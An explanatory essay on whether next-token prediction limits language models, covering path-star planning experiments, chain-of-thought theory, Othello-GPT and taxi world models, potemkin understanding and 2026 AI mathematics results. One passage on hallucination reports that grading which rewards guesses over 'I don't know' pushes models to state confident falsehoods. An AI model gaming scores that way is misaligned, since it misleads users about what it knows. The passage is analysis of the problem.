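In ordinary training, the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. To predict 9, it only has to look at the previous token, 71, and find the link that begins with 71. It can then predict 40 the same way. The model soon learns this shortcut, and after that, training on those tokens doesn't help it learn to trace a path backwards.

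Only the first step remains for learning the real method, and the model gets no credit there for partial progress. Suppose the model could apply any of ten operations at each of four stages, and only one combination finds the right arm. It would have to search 10,000 combinations, and getting three stages right would be no better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 examples each, in most cases until they fitted the training data perfectly, and then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, wrote the whole path correctly when each arm had four points beyond the start.

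| Training method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Answer written in reverse | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| All answer tokens predicted at once | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the model did about as well as someone who picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. The researchers confirmed this by choosing a random first step for the model. Except on the graphs with 20 arms, the model then nearly always followed the chosen arm to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

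Reversing the answer makes every step easy. The model writes 40, 9, 71, 3, and at each point only one link leads back towards the start. The failure came from the order of the answer, combined with a training method that revealed most of the answer. One-token prediction can't have caused it, because the reversed model still predicts one token at a time.

The third method removes the shortcut by hiding the earlier answer tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The model learned the points nearest the goal first and then worked backwards. But models are harder to train this way. Small models failed on almost every graph, and GPT-2 Large failed when the arms were much longer or there were 20 of them.

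In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have since proved part of the explanation for a simplified two-layer transformer. Training it to predict several tokens leads it to look at the end point first and then trace the path backwards. Predicting several tokens also beat ordinary training in experiments on arithmetic puzzles and logic problems.

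Others have solved the path-star task without giving up the standard architecture. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, attributes the failure to too much training signal from the easy tokens and offers several training changes that fix it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports success rates close to 100% for a model that also learns to predict its own next internal state. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that a model can learn to plan on a fixed graph that it memorises during training instead of reading in the prompt.

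The original failure is still easy to reproduce. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), next-token models again scored about 20% on graphs with five arms. Diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over several rounds, learned the task in some training runs but made no progress in others.

Bachmann and Nagarajan do not formally prove that ordinary training must fail, and they did not test very large models. They conjecture that a model trained on novels would be bad at plot twists for the same reason, since an author has to plan a twist before writing the chapters that lead up to it. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens with ordinary text, which contains many more clues than a list of random numbers.

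### Tasks with many good answers

Reversing the answer helps only when some order makes each token easy to predict. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where no order does this and the model has to invent something new.

One of their simpler tasks resembles making up a pun. In "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the punchline comes last, but whoever writes the joke has to think of it first to choose the shoes and the spies. In the artificial version, the model learns a hidden set of parents and children and has to write two children followed by the parent they share. It is efficient to choose the parent first. A next-token model instead learns to infer the parent from the two children before it, the same shortcut as in the path-star task. It then has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 100 parents who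 each have 50 children, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

Writing the parent first would remove this difficulty, but reordering wouldn't help with another of their tasks, in which the model has to name three points that are all linked to one another. Each point depends equally on the other two, so no order is better than any other.

The researchers scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding multi-token prediction raised the score of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, up to about fivefold. Models trained on next-token prediction mostly failed by repeating their training examples. Starting each training example with a meaningless random string also helped. Given new strings, the model could then produce varied answers even if it always chose its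 most probable token.

These results show that next-token training can waste data, but they don't show that it can't learn the task at all. The advantage should shrink as the training set grows, and in a first test on news summaries the gain in variety was slight. Nagarajan and colleagues leave open how reinforcement learning or written reasoning would affect these results, but they doubt that writing out candidates one by one is an efficient way to search a very large space.

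### How far newer models look ahead

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested more recent models on the path-star graph. They asked the models for only the first step on the correct arm, without written reasoning, and counted any accuracy clearly above chance as success.

| Model | Longest arm solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 points |
| GPT-4o, after training on the task | 5 points |
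| Qwen3-32B, after training on the task | 5 points |
| GPT-5.4, given worked examples in the prompt | 7 points |

The first row qualifies Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 result. The shortest arms in their main tests had four points, slightly more than this small transformer can handle, so a model could fail those tests completely and still have some ability to look ahead. The rest of the table is less encouraging about scale. GPT-4o is vastly larger than the 1.6-million-parameter transformer but looks only two points further ahead. GPT-5.4 might do better with training on the task, but OpenAI doesn't offer that for this model.

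The limit depends heavily on how the model learns. Models that Xu and colleagues trained only on arms of six, seven or eight points never beat chance, but models trained on shorter arms could go on to solve arms of up to eight points. So models could carry out a method at lengths where they could not discover it. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed easy and hard problems. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness when every attempt fails, and easier problems help there too.

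Written reasoning removed almost all of the difficulty. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path backwards before answering solved arms of 20 points, the longest in the study, after only 20 parameter updates.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test of the same kind in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). They gave Gemini 3 Pro, with written reasoning switched on, puzzles about towers of blocks. The prompt listed in scrambled order which block rested on which. Gemini had to find certain blocks, clear away everything above them and stack them in a new tower. The table corresponds to the starting point of a path-star graph, and each tower to an arm.

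Gemini found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. LAMA, a standard planning program, failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans beyond about 25 target blocks. Over the whole series, which went up to 220 target blocks, about 58% of Gemini's plans worked and 21% were as short as possible, so the paper's summary is too generous in describing them as close to perfect.

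Gemini seems to have succeeded by working through the towers one block at a time, since its reasoning used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, on easy and hard problems alike. Most failures came where the reasoning was already very long. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore solve big problems of the path-star kind if it is allowed to write out its working first, though it isn't reliable at the largest sizes.

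### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Writing helps for a mathematical reason. A transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of consecutive steps per token stays the same.

Suppose five cards lie in a row and a list gives pairs of positions to swap. The obvious way to find the final order is to make the swaps in order, so a list of 10 swaps takes 10 consecutive steps and a list of 10,000 takes 10,000. A transformer that has to answer at once has the same number of layers for either list.

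*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what a transformer can compute if it can first write intermediate tokens, usually called a "chain of thought". The number of tokens the transformer needs depends on the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
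| About log n | Slightly more at best, and only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the card problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the card example, the model can write down the new order after each swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the model can easily work it out in a single pass. The written text serves as memory, and every extra token gives the model another run through all its layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of such results, notes that a transformer with no limit on its written reasoning can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

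These proofs cover a whole class of predictors, but they have conditions. The claim that a transformer can't solve the card problem in one pass depends on an unproven conjecture that most experts believe. It also concerns lists of unlimited length, since a big enough transformer could handle every list up to some maximum length. The positive results assume an idealised transformer with slightly modified layers. Even when a solution is mathematically possible, the reasoning could be too long to be practical.

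The theorems therefore don't explain every failure to answer at once. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so DeepSeek V3's trouble with more than six numbers is evidence about V3, not about transformers in general. The theorems also can't explain why the small transformer got no further than arms of three points, because adding layers did not help it and similar models trained differently get much further.

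### Whether training can find the solution

Merrill and Sabharwal show that suitable parameters exist, but not that a model would learn them from data. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, given a suitable set of training texts that spell out the steps.

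The predictor in the proof is linear, so it can only take weighted sums of its inputs and pick the token with the highest score. It can't compute in one step whether exactly one of two bits is 1. But it can first compute whether both are 1, writing 1 if they are and 0 if not, and then add the two bits and subtract twice the number it wrote. For the bits 1 and 1 this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and for 1 and 0 it gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Any computer program breaks down into small operations like these, and text that shows every intermediate result lets the predictor learn each operation separately.

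Malach defines a task's length complexity as the number of intermediate tokens it requires. A more powerful predictor can use fewer, so a developer can make up for a smaller network with longer reasoning. In one experiment, a fairly basic network of 775 million parameters, without the attention layers that define a transformer, learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples. It did about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters.

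The theorem rules out any general claim that next-token prediction is too simple to learn complicated reasoning. It applies much less to training on web text, because people seldom write down every step of their thinking. A textbook proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a novel leaves out its author's plan. Reinforcement learning partly fills this gap for problems whose answers a program can check, but no comparable checker exists for writing a good novel.

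### The pull of common text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that being trained to predict the next token still affects how language models perform when people use them for other tasks. A model decoding a cipher, for example, tends to do better if the hidden message is an ordinary sentence than if it is an odd one. It also tends to do better with a common type of cipher than with a rare one, although the rules may be equally simple.

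A good predictor should lean towards common words when it is unsure. Suppose the evidence in a coded message favours an unusual word over a common one by 20 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as frequent in text. The common word is then the better guess, by 5 to 1. If the model works through the cipher carefully and the evidence improves to 2,000 to 1, the unusual word becomes the better guess, by 20 to 1. Word frequency matters less as the model becomes more certain, so this effect need not set a fixed limit on what prediction can do.

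Results from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fit this account. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up study, found that o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the right answer was a probable piece of text, and the rarity of a task still affected its performance when the task was hard. Rare tasks could also require more reasoning tokens.

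That study is two years old, and the block puzzles offer a rough check on a newer model. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the same puzzles as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini 3 Pro began to fail at around 90 target blocks on this unfamiliar version, earlier than on the familiar one, and failed consistently after 150. But in another series, where the number of towers, their height and the number of targets grew together, it solved some larger problems in the abstract version than in the familiar one. Unfamiliar wording seems to make Gemini less reliable without reducing the maximum size of problem it can solve.

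### False statements from a good predictor

Another argument concerns models that predict text very well. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a good predictor of text should still make some false statements, even if its training data contains no errors.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the statements about birthdays in newly written text concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere in the training data. A model that imitates text accurately has to make such statements about as often as people do. It can only guess the dates, so nearly all of these statements will be wrong, which makes about a fifth of its birthday statements false. If it mentioned only birthdays that appeared in its training data, it would make fewer errors but predict real text less accurately.

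The 20% is an example of what statisticians call the missing mass, which they can estimate as the share of statements that appear exactly once in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) restates the theorem with its conditions. The model must be calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to groups of texts match how often those texts occur. Plausible falsehoods must also far outnumber true statements, and the training data must not indicate which unseen statements are true. Birthdays fit these conditions well, but sums don't, because a model that has learned addition can work out a total it has never seen.

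The theorem covers models that imitate text, which a finished chatbot doesn't have to do. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, it could decline to answer or look it up. A system that answered "I don't know" to every question would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly.

Chatbots still make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got it right. The paper treats such falsehoods as a special case of ordinary statistical error. Its analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or transformers, and it also covers systems that reason or search for documents. It would therefore also apply to a method that produces several tokens at once.

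They also blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so a developer who trains for high scores will end up with a model that guesses. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, the same guess would lose 0.125 points on average, and answering "I don't know" would score higher.

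## Whether better prediction produces understanding

The limits that theorists have proved for next-token predictors do not rule out a predictor that understands what it reads. Whether better prediction produces understanding depends partly on which of the three common meanings of "understanding" one uses, and each requires different evidence.

### Three meanings of understanding

One meaning of "understanding" is reliable performance on new cases. A child who understands long division can divide numbers that never came up in class. Researchers can test for this with new questions, or by changing old ones so that memorised answers and superficial clues no longer help.

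*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test that BERT, an early Google language model, seemed to pass. The model read an argument and had to choose which of two statements fitted it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. BERT scored almost as well as people. Another team then noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When the team changed the questions to remove this clue, BERT did little better than chance.

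Understanding can also mean having an accurate internal model of how the subject works. A driver with a mental map of a city can get around a closed road, while one who has only memorised a list of turns is stuck. Researchers can look inside a network for an equivalent of this map and check that the network uses it. They can also examine only the network's answers and check whether they all fit one consistent map.

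Other people use "understanding" to mean a grasp of meaning that is tied to the world or to experience, which researchers call grounding. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. A language model can use the word correctly, but it has no body and has never felt one. Part of grounding is easy to test, for example by showing a model a photograph and asking it to point to the dog. There is no agreed test for the part that concerns feeling, so experiments on today's models don't settle whether they have it.

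In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Respondents could interpret "understand" in different ways, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the word means.

Mitchell and Krakauer divide the dispute into questions that match the three meanings fairly well. Is it simply a mistake to speak of understanding in a system that only links words to other words? Do these systems form concepts like ours, and does scaling improve those concepts? If they don't form such concepts, could enormous collections of statistics serve the same purpose?

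### The argument from prediction and compression

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case for prediction in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. In his example, recorded in the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the detective on the last page of a detective novel has gathered everyone and is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argued that getting better at predicting that name means understanding the story better.

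Suppose a model has to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel with five suspects. A model that has not followed the plot gives each name a probability of 0.2, so its loss on that token is 1.61. A model that has solved the case might give the right name 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. A model could do somewhat better than 0.2 by knowing the genre, because the murderer is seldom the first person the police suspect. But to reach 0.95 consistently on unfamiliar novels, it would almost certainly have to use the clues.

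The more general argument is that the best way to compress data is often to describe the process that produced them. A table of all the products of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries and takes up hundreds of megabytes, but a program of a few lines can regenerate it and also works for five-digit numbers. Text comes from people, who have thoughts and feelings and live in a physical world. Sutskever therefore calls text "a projection of the world" and expects a model that compresses it very well to represent the people and the world behind it.

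An early OpenAI experiment had encouraged Sutskever. A small network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews developed a neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. In 2026, Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, restated the link between prediction and compression.

The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, and real ones are imperfect. The culprit's name hardly affects the average loss, and neither do the few tokens that decide whether a program works. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, raising the probability a model gives the name from 0.2 to 0.95 lowers the average loss by only 0.000016, so nobody can tell from the loss when a model will start identifying culprits correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said about OpenAI's loss chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear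 at which level.

Sutskever also thinks prediction could let a model surpass the people it learned from. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested asking a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person existed, the model could extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people.

This assumes that models can generalise, since no training text shows what that person would write. By November 2025 Sutskever sounded less sure that they do this well. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called their ability to generalise "inadequate". He was puzzled that models did so well on benchmarks but so badly in practical use, and wondered whether reinforcement learning or poorly chosen data was the cause.

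### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system that learns only from text can't reach understanding, however well it predicts. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people want to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves an actual window, which is not a piece of language. Text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it lacks the information needed to learn how the two are related.

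"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gradually becomes good at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

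The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

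They make the same point about the programming language Java. If a model trained on all the correct Java code on GitHub but had no data on what the programs do when they run, it would have no way to learn how to execute them.

Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, which at least shows that the octopus would need less contact with the world than the story suggests. The octopus heard only two people chatting, while web text includes survival guides, zoology and court reports. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many answers. But the multiplication program gets new products right without storing any, and a predictor might likewise learn how ropes, sticks and catapults behave in relation to one another.

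Sutskever's example is that models trained only on text could identify red as more like orange than like blue. He thinks visual information leaks into text slowly, so what is hard to learn from the billion or so words a person hears in a lifetime may be easier to learn from trillions.

It is still unclear whether relations among words are enough for meaning. Suppose a geographer knows the distance between every pair of towns in an unfamiliar country but nothing else about where they are. She can draw an accurate map, but she can't tell which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. Text might likewise determine how concepts relate to one another without determining what they refer to in the world. But if the geographer learns the positions of three towns that don't lie in a line, she can place all the others. Similarly, connecting a few concepts to the world might help connect many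 of the others.

Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other links to the world. They also accept that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs, but they count the ability to interpret these tests as grounding that a developer has to supply. These concessions matter because GPT-4 could already take images as input, and during reinforcement learning companies now run the code that models write and reward code that works. The octopus argument may well be right about a pure text predictor's grasp of physical things, but the leading companies no longer build many systems of that kind.

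### A game board inside a predictor

Researchers can more easily investigate whether predictors form internal models, because they can choose a small world in which they know all the facts. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs on the board, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

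The researchers trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, one for each playable square, and included no description of the rules or the board. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began on one particular square of the four possible opening squares, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

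The team then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained probes, small separate programs that use the network's internal numbers to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of those numbers, while a non-linear one can combine them in more complicated ways. The next table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

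| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe might find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the internal board helps cause the predictions.

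*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a bird that overhears people playing Othello and starts calling out legal moves. The players then discover that it has laid out two kinds of seed in a grid that matches their board. Li and colleagues did the equivalent of swapping one seed, and the calls changed. Like the octopus, the bird hears only messages, but its grid shows that messages alone can be enough to reconstruct the situation they describe.

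*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) explained why the linear probes had done poorly. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The same internal signal therefore means black on odd moves and white on even ones, so a single weighted sum can't reliably detect black discs. Linear probes worked once the researchers trained them to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", which showed that the network had a simple model of the board, though not in the terms people had expected.

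Later work has mostly supported this result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) raised the concern that probing might have produced some of the earlier findings. It tested seven kinds of model, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, with a different method and reported more direct evidence for an internal board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves.

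Othello is an unusually favourable case, though. The moves determine the board completely, the rules never change, and random games visit a wide range of positions. A newspaper article describes only a tiny part of the world and may contain mistakes or lies.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied a more realistic world. They took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records, turned each ride into a series of turns through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The models predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Probes suggested that the networks also tracked the taxi's location.

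The street map reconstructed from the models' directions looked little like Manhattan, with streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning broke down when they had to handle detours.

A model can make excellent predictions without a coherent map because most predictions don't depend on the whole map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it has no information about the state of the board.

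They also prove that a model has fully recovered the rules of its world if it has exactly the right set of possible next tokens in every situation, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a model that is only nearly always right. Sutskever's argument has the same gap, since predicting every novel perfectly would require solving the crimes, but predicting very well on average would not.

A single turn seldom distinguishes two intersections, because many have the same exits, so Vafa and colleagues tested longer sequences of turns. If two routes end at the same intersection, a model with a coherent map should accept the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different intersections, it should recognise journeys that are possible from only one of them. These tests also exposed incoherent models of Othello and logic puzzles, so finding a representation of the board with a probe doesn't show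 that the network's knowledge of the game is complete.

The failure in Manhattan may be due as much to the network's design as to prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* repeated the taxi experiment with 48 layers instead of 12. The extra depth improved performance substantially, but wider layers hardly helped. This is expected, because keeping track of a position takes many consecutive steps. The repeat also avoided test routes that needed longer planning than the training routes, because planning mistakes can look like mistakes in the model's map.

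### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as a move towards compact models of causes, and their example is astronomy. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. Knowing the ellipse is enough to predict where a planet will be next year, but with the law one can also work out what would happen if another star passed by.

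In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a predictor moves, as physics did, from Kepler's description of orbits to Newton's explanation of them. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets, then gave it a small amount of data for a new task and watched how it extrapolated, a method called an inductive bias probe. Because a little data fits many answers, the model's extrapolation depends on its own assumptions. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate towards Newton's forces.

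It predicted the orbits very well but did not extrapolate this way. The researchers also used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits some numbers, on the forces it predicted, and the resulting law made no physical sense. More data did not help much. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the failure persisted when a transformer about the size of GPT-2 trained on as many as 20 billion tokens.

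This result counts against the compression argument. Newton's law is about as short a description of many solar systems as possible, yet training produced a model that predicted well by other means. A planet's recent positions already reveal its ellipse, so the model could continue the curve without representing any force. People also predicted orbits without knowing the force behind them for nearly 80 years, between Kepler's first laws in 1609 and Newton's explanation in 1687, and many would say Kepler understood something about the planets.

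Models that did better on such probes also did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. An internal model of how things work therefore helps with new cases, which links two of the three meanings of understanding.

This failure doesn't show that prediction can't lead to physical laws. *From Kepler to Newton* attributes it to assumptions that researchers build into a transformer, which they can change. The models were also small and trained only on orbits. Large language models are trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, though they won't necessarily use it.

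### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) examines the gap between stating an idea and using it. A teacher can learn a lot about a student from a few good questions, because people who answer them correctly rarely misunderstand the rest of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models could often answer these "keystone questions" without being able to use the concept. They called this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

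A model might correctly define the sunk cost fallacy as continuing with something because of money already spent, yet fail to recognise it in someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Next-token training makes this gap possible. The web contains many definitions of the fallacy and many stories of people committing it, but few of the stories name it. A model can become good at predicting both kinds of text without connecting them.

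People also define fallacies and then commit them, so a single such error by a model proves little. The study is more useful for interpreting test scores. Examiners assume that a person who answers a sample of questions correctly knows the rest of the subject. If models fail in different ways from people, the same score can be weaker evidence of knowledge for a model than for a student. Testing each concept in several ways, on new examples, would largely fix this, and passing would be good evidence that a model performs reliably.

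### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematical results are much harder to dismiss as potemkin understanding. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that gave a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

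Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. Nor could it have passed Lean's check by relying on a superficial clue, as BERT did with the word "not". Mitchell and Krakauer warn of the Eliza effect, the human tendency to attribute understanding to a machine that writes fluently, but style does not affect whether a proof passes Lean's check. If understanding means success on new cases, this is about as strong as a single piece of evidence can be.

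A celebrated proof is weaker evidence of reliability, because a checker lets researchers discard every failed attempt, and the proof doesn't show how often the same system gets stuck or goes wrong. A correct proof also doesn't show directly what happens inside the model. A blind search could never find a proof that long, so Claude must have had some way to recognise promising steps. But the taxi models found short routes even though their internal map was incoherent, and nobody has published a comparable test of whether Claude represents prime numbers coherently.

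Success in mathematics is also little evidence of grounding. Bender and Koller allow that people can communicate about abstract worlds, and nobody has to see or touch a prime number to understand it. Most of what one needs to know about it is in axioms and definitions, which are text. Mathematics is the subject a pure text predictor would be most likely to understand, if it could understand any, so success there doesn't show that a model knows what a coconut is.

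In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to treating solved problems as the field's goal. Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

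The medallists are concerned mainly with human understanding and do not claim that AI understands nothing. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until a textbook could explain them to students. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of "true/false" answers will replace this process. Their point also applies indirectly to machines. A famous problem, like a keystone question, was a good test of insight because only people attempted it, and it may be a less reliable test of a system that works differently.

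In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that a whole community may have to interpret what an AI system produces, as sometimes happens with human work.

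Within days, the Riemann proof shrank to less than a two-hundredth of its original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, used computer checks to confirm the 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. Some of the reduction may be just tidying. But if understanding involves compact explanations, as Mitchell and Krakauer suggest, shortening a proof is at least a step toward understanding that outsiders can measure.

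Mitchell and Krakauer expected large statistical models to do best where a huge store of recorded knowledge exists, and human minds to do best where data are scarce and the mechanisms are clear. Research mathematics seems closer to the second case, so the 2026 results count against that forecast. The results fit better with another of Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestions, that these systems may have a new form of understanding that differs from the human one.

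None of these results shows what next-token prediction can do alone. In 2023, Sutskever said that the training after pretraining taught GPT-4 how to behave and gave it no new knowledge. That description doesn't fit models that have since practised on vast numbers of problems with checkable answers. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, at least until Claude overtook him near the end. A company could test how much of the achievement is due to prediction by giving a base model the same guidance, proof checker and number of attempts. No company has published such an experiment.

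## How to tell a ceiling of method from a ceiling of possibility

When a developer's models stop improving, they may have reached either of two kinds of limit. The developer can get past a ceiling of method by changing the training method, the data or the architecture. No method can get past a ceiling of possibility, because the information or computation needed does not exist. The claim that next-token prediction can never reach understanding describes only a ceiling of method, but it is a very broad claim, since it has to hold for every network, data set and budget.

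A ceiling of method and a ceiling of possibility look the same on a chart, as do several more ordinary problems. Researchers can tell them apart by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the curve moves.

| Possible cause of a flat curve | What to change | Sign that this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Worn-out or faulty test | The questions | The same models still improve on a fresh, checked test |
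| Pause in investment | Training compute | Results improve as the existing scaling law predicts |
| Poor training recipe | Settings such as the learning rate | The same network does better on the same data |
| The objective | What training rewards | The same network learns the task from the same data |
| Missing information | What the model gets to see | Loss falls on the tokens that depended on it |
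| No efficient procedure | Nothing, since this needs a proof | A theorem covers every procedure, including ones nobody has tried |

### When the test is at fault

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the model's repair works. Over six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a slowdown.

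OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many of the tests required details that the problem description left out. For example, one required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

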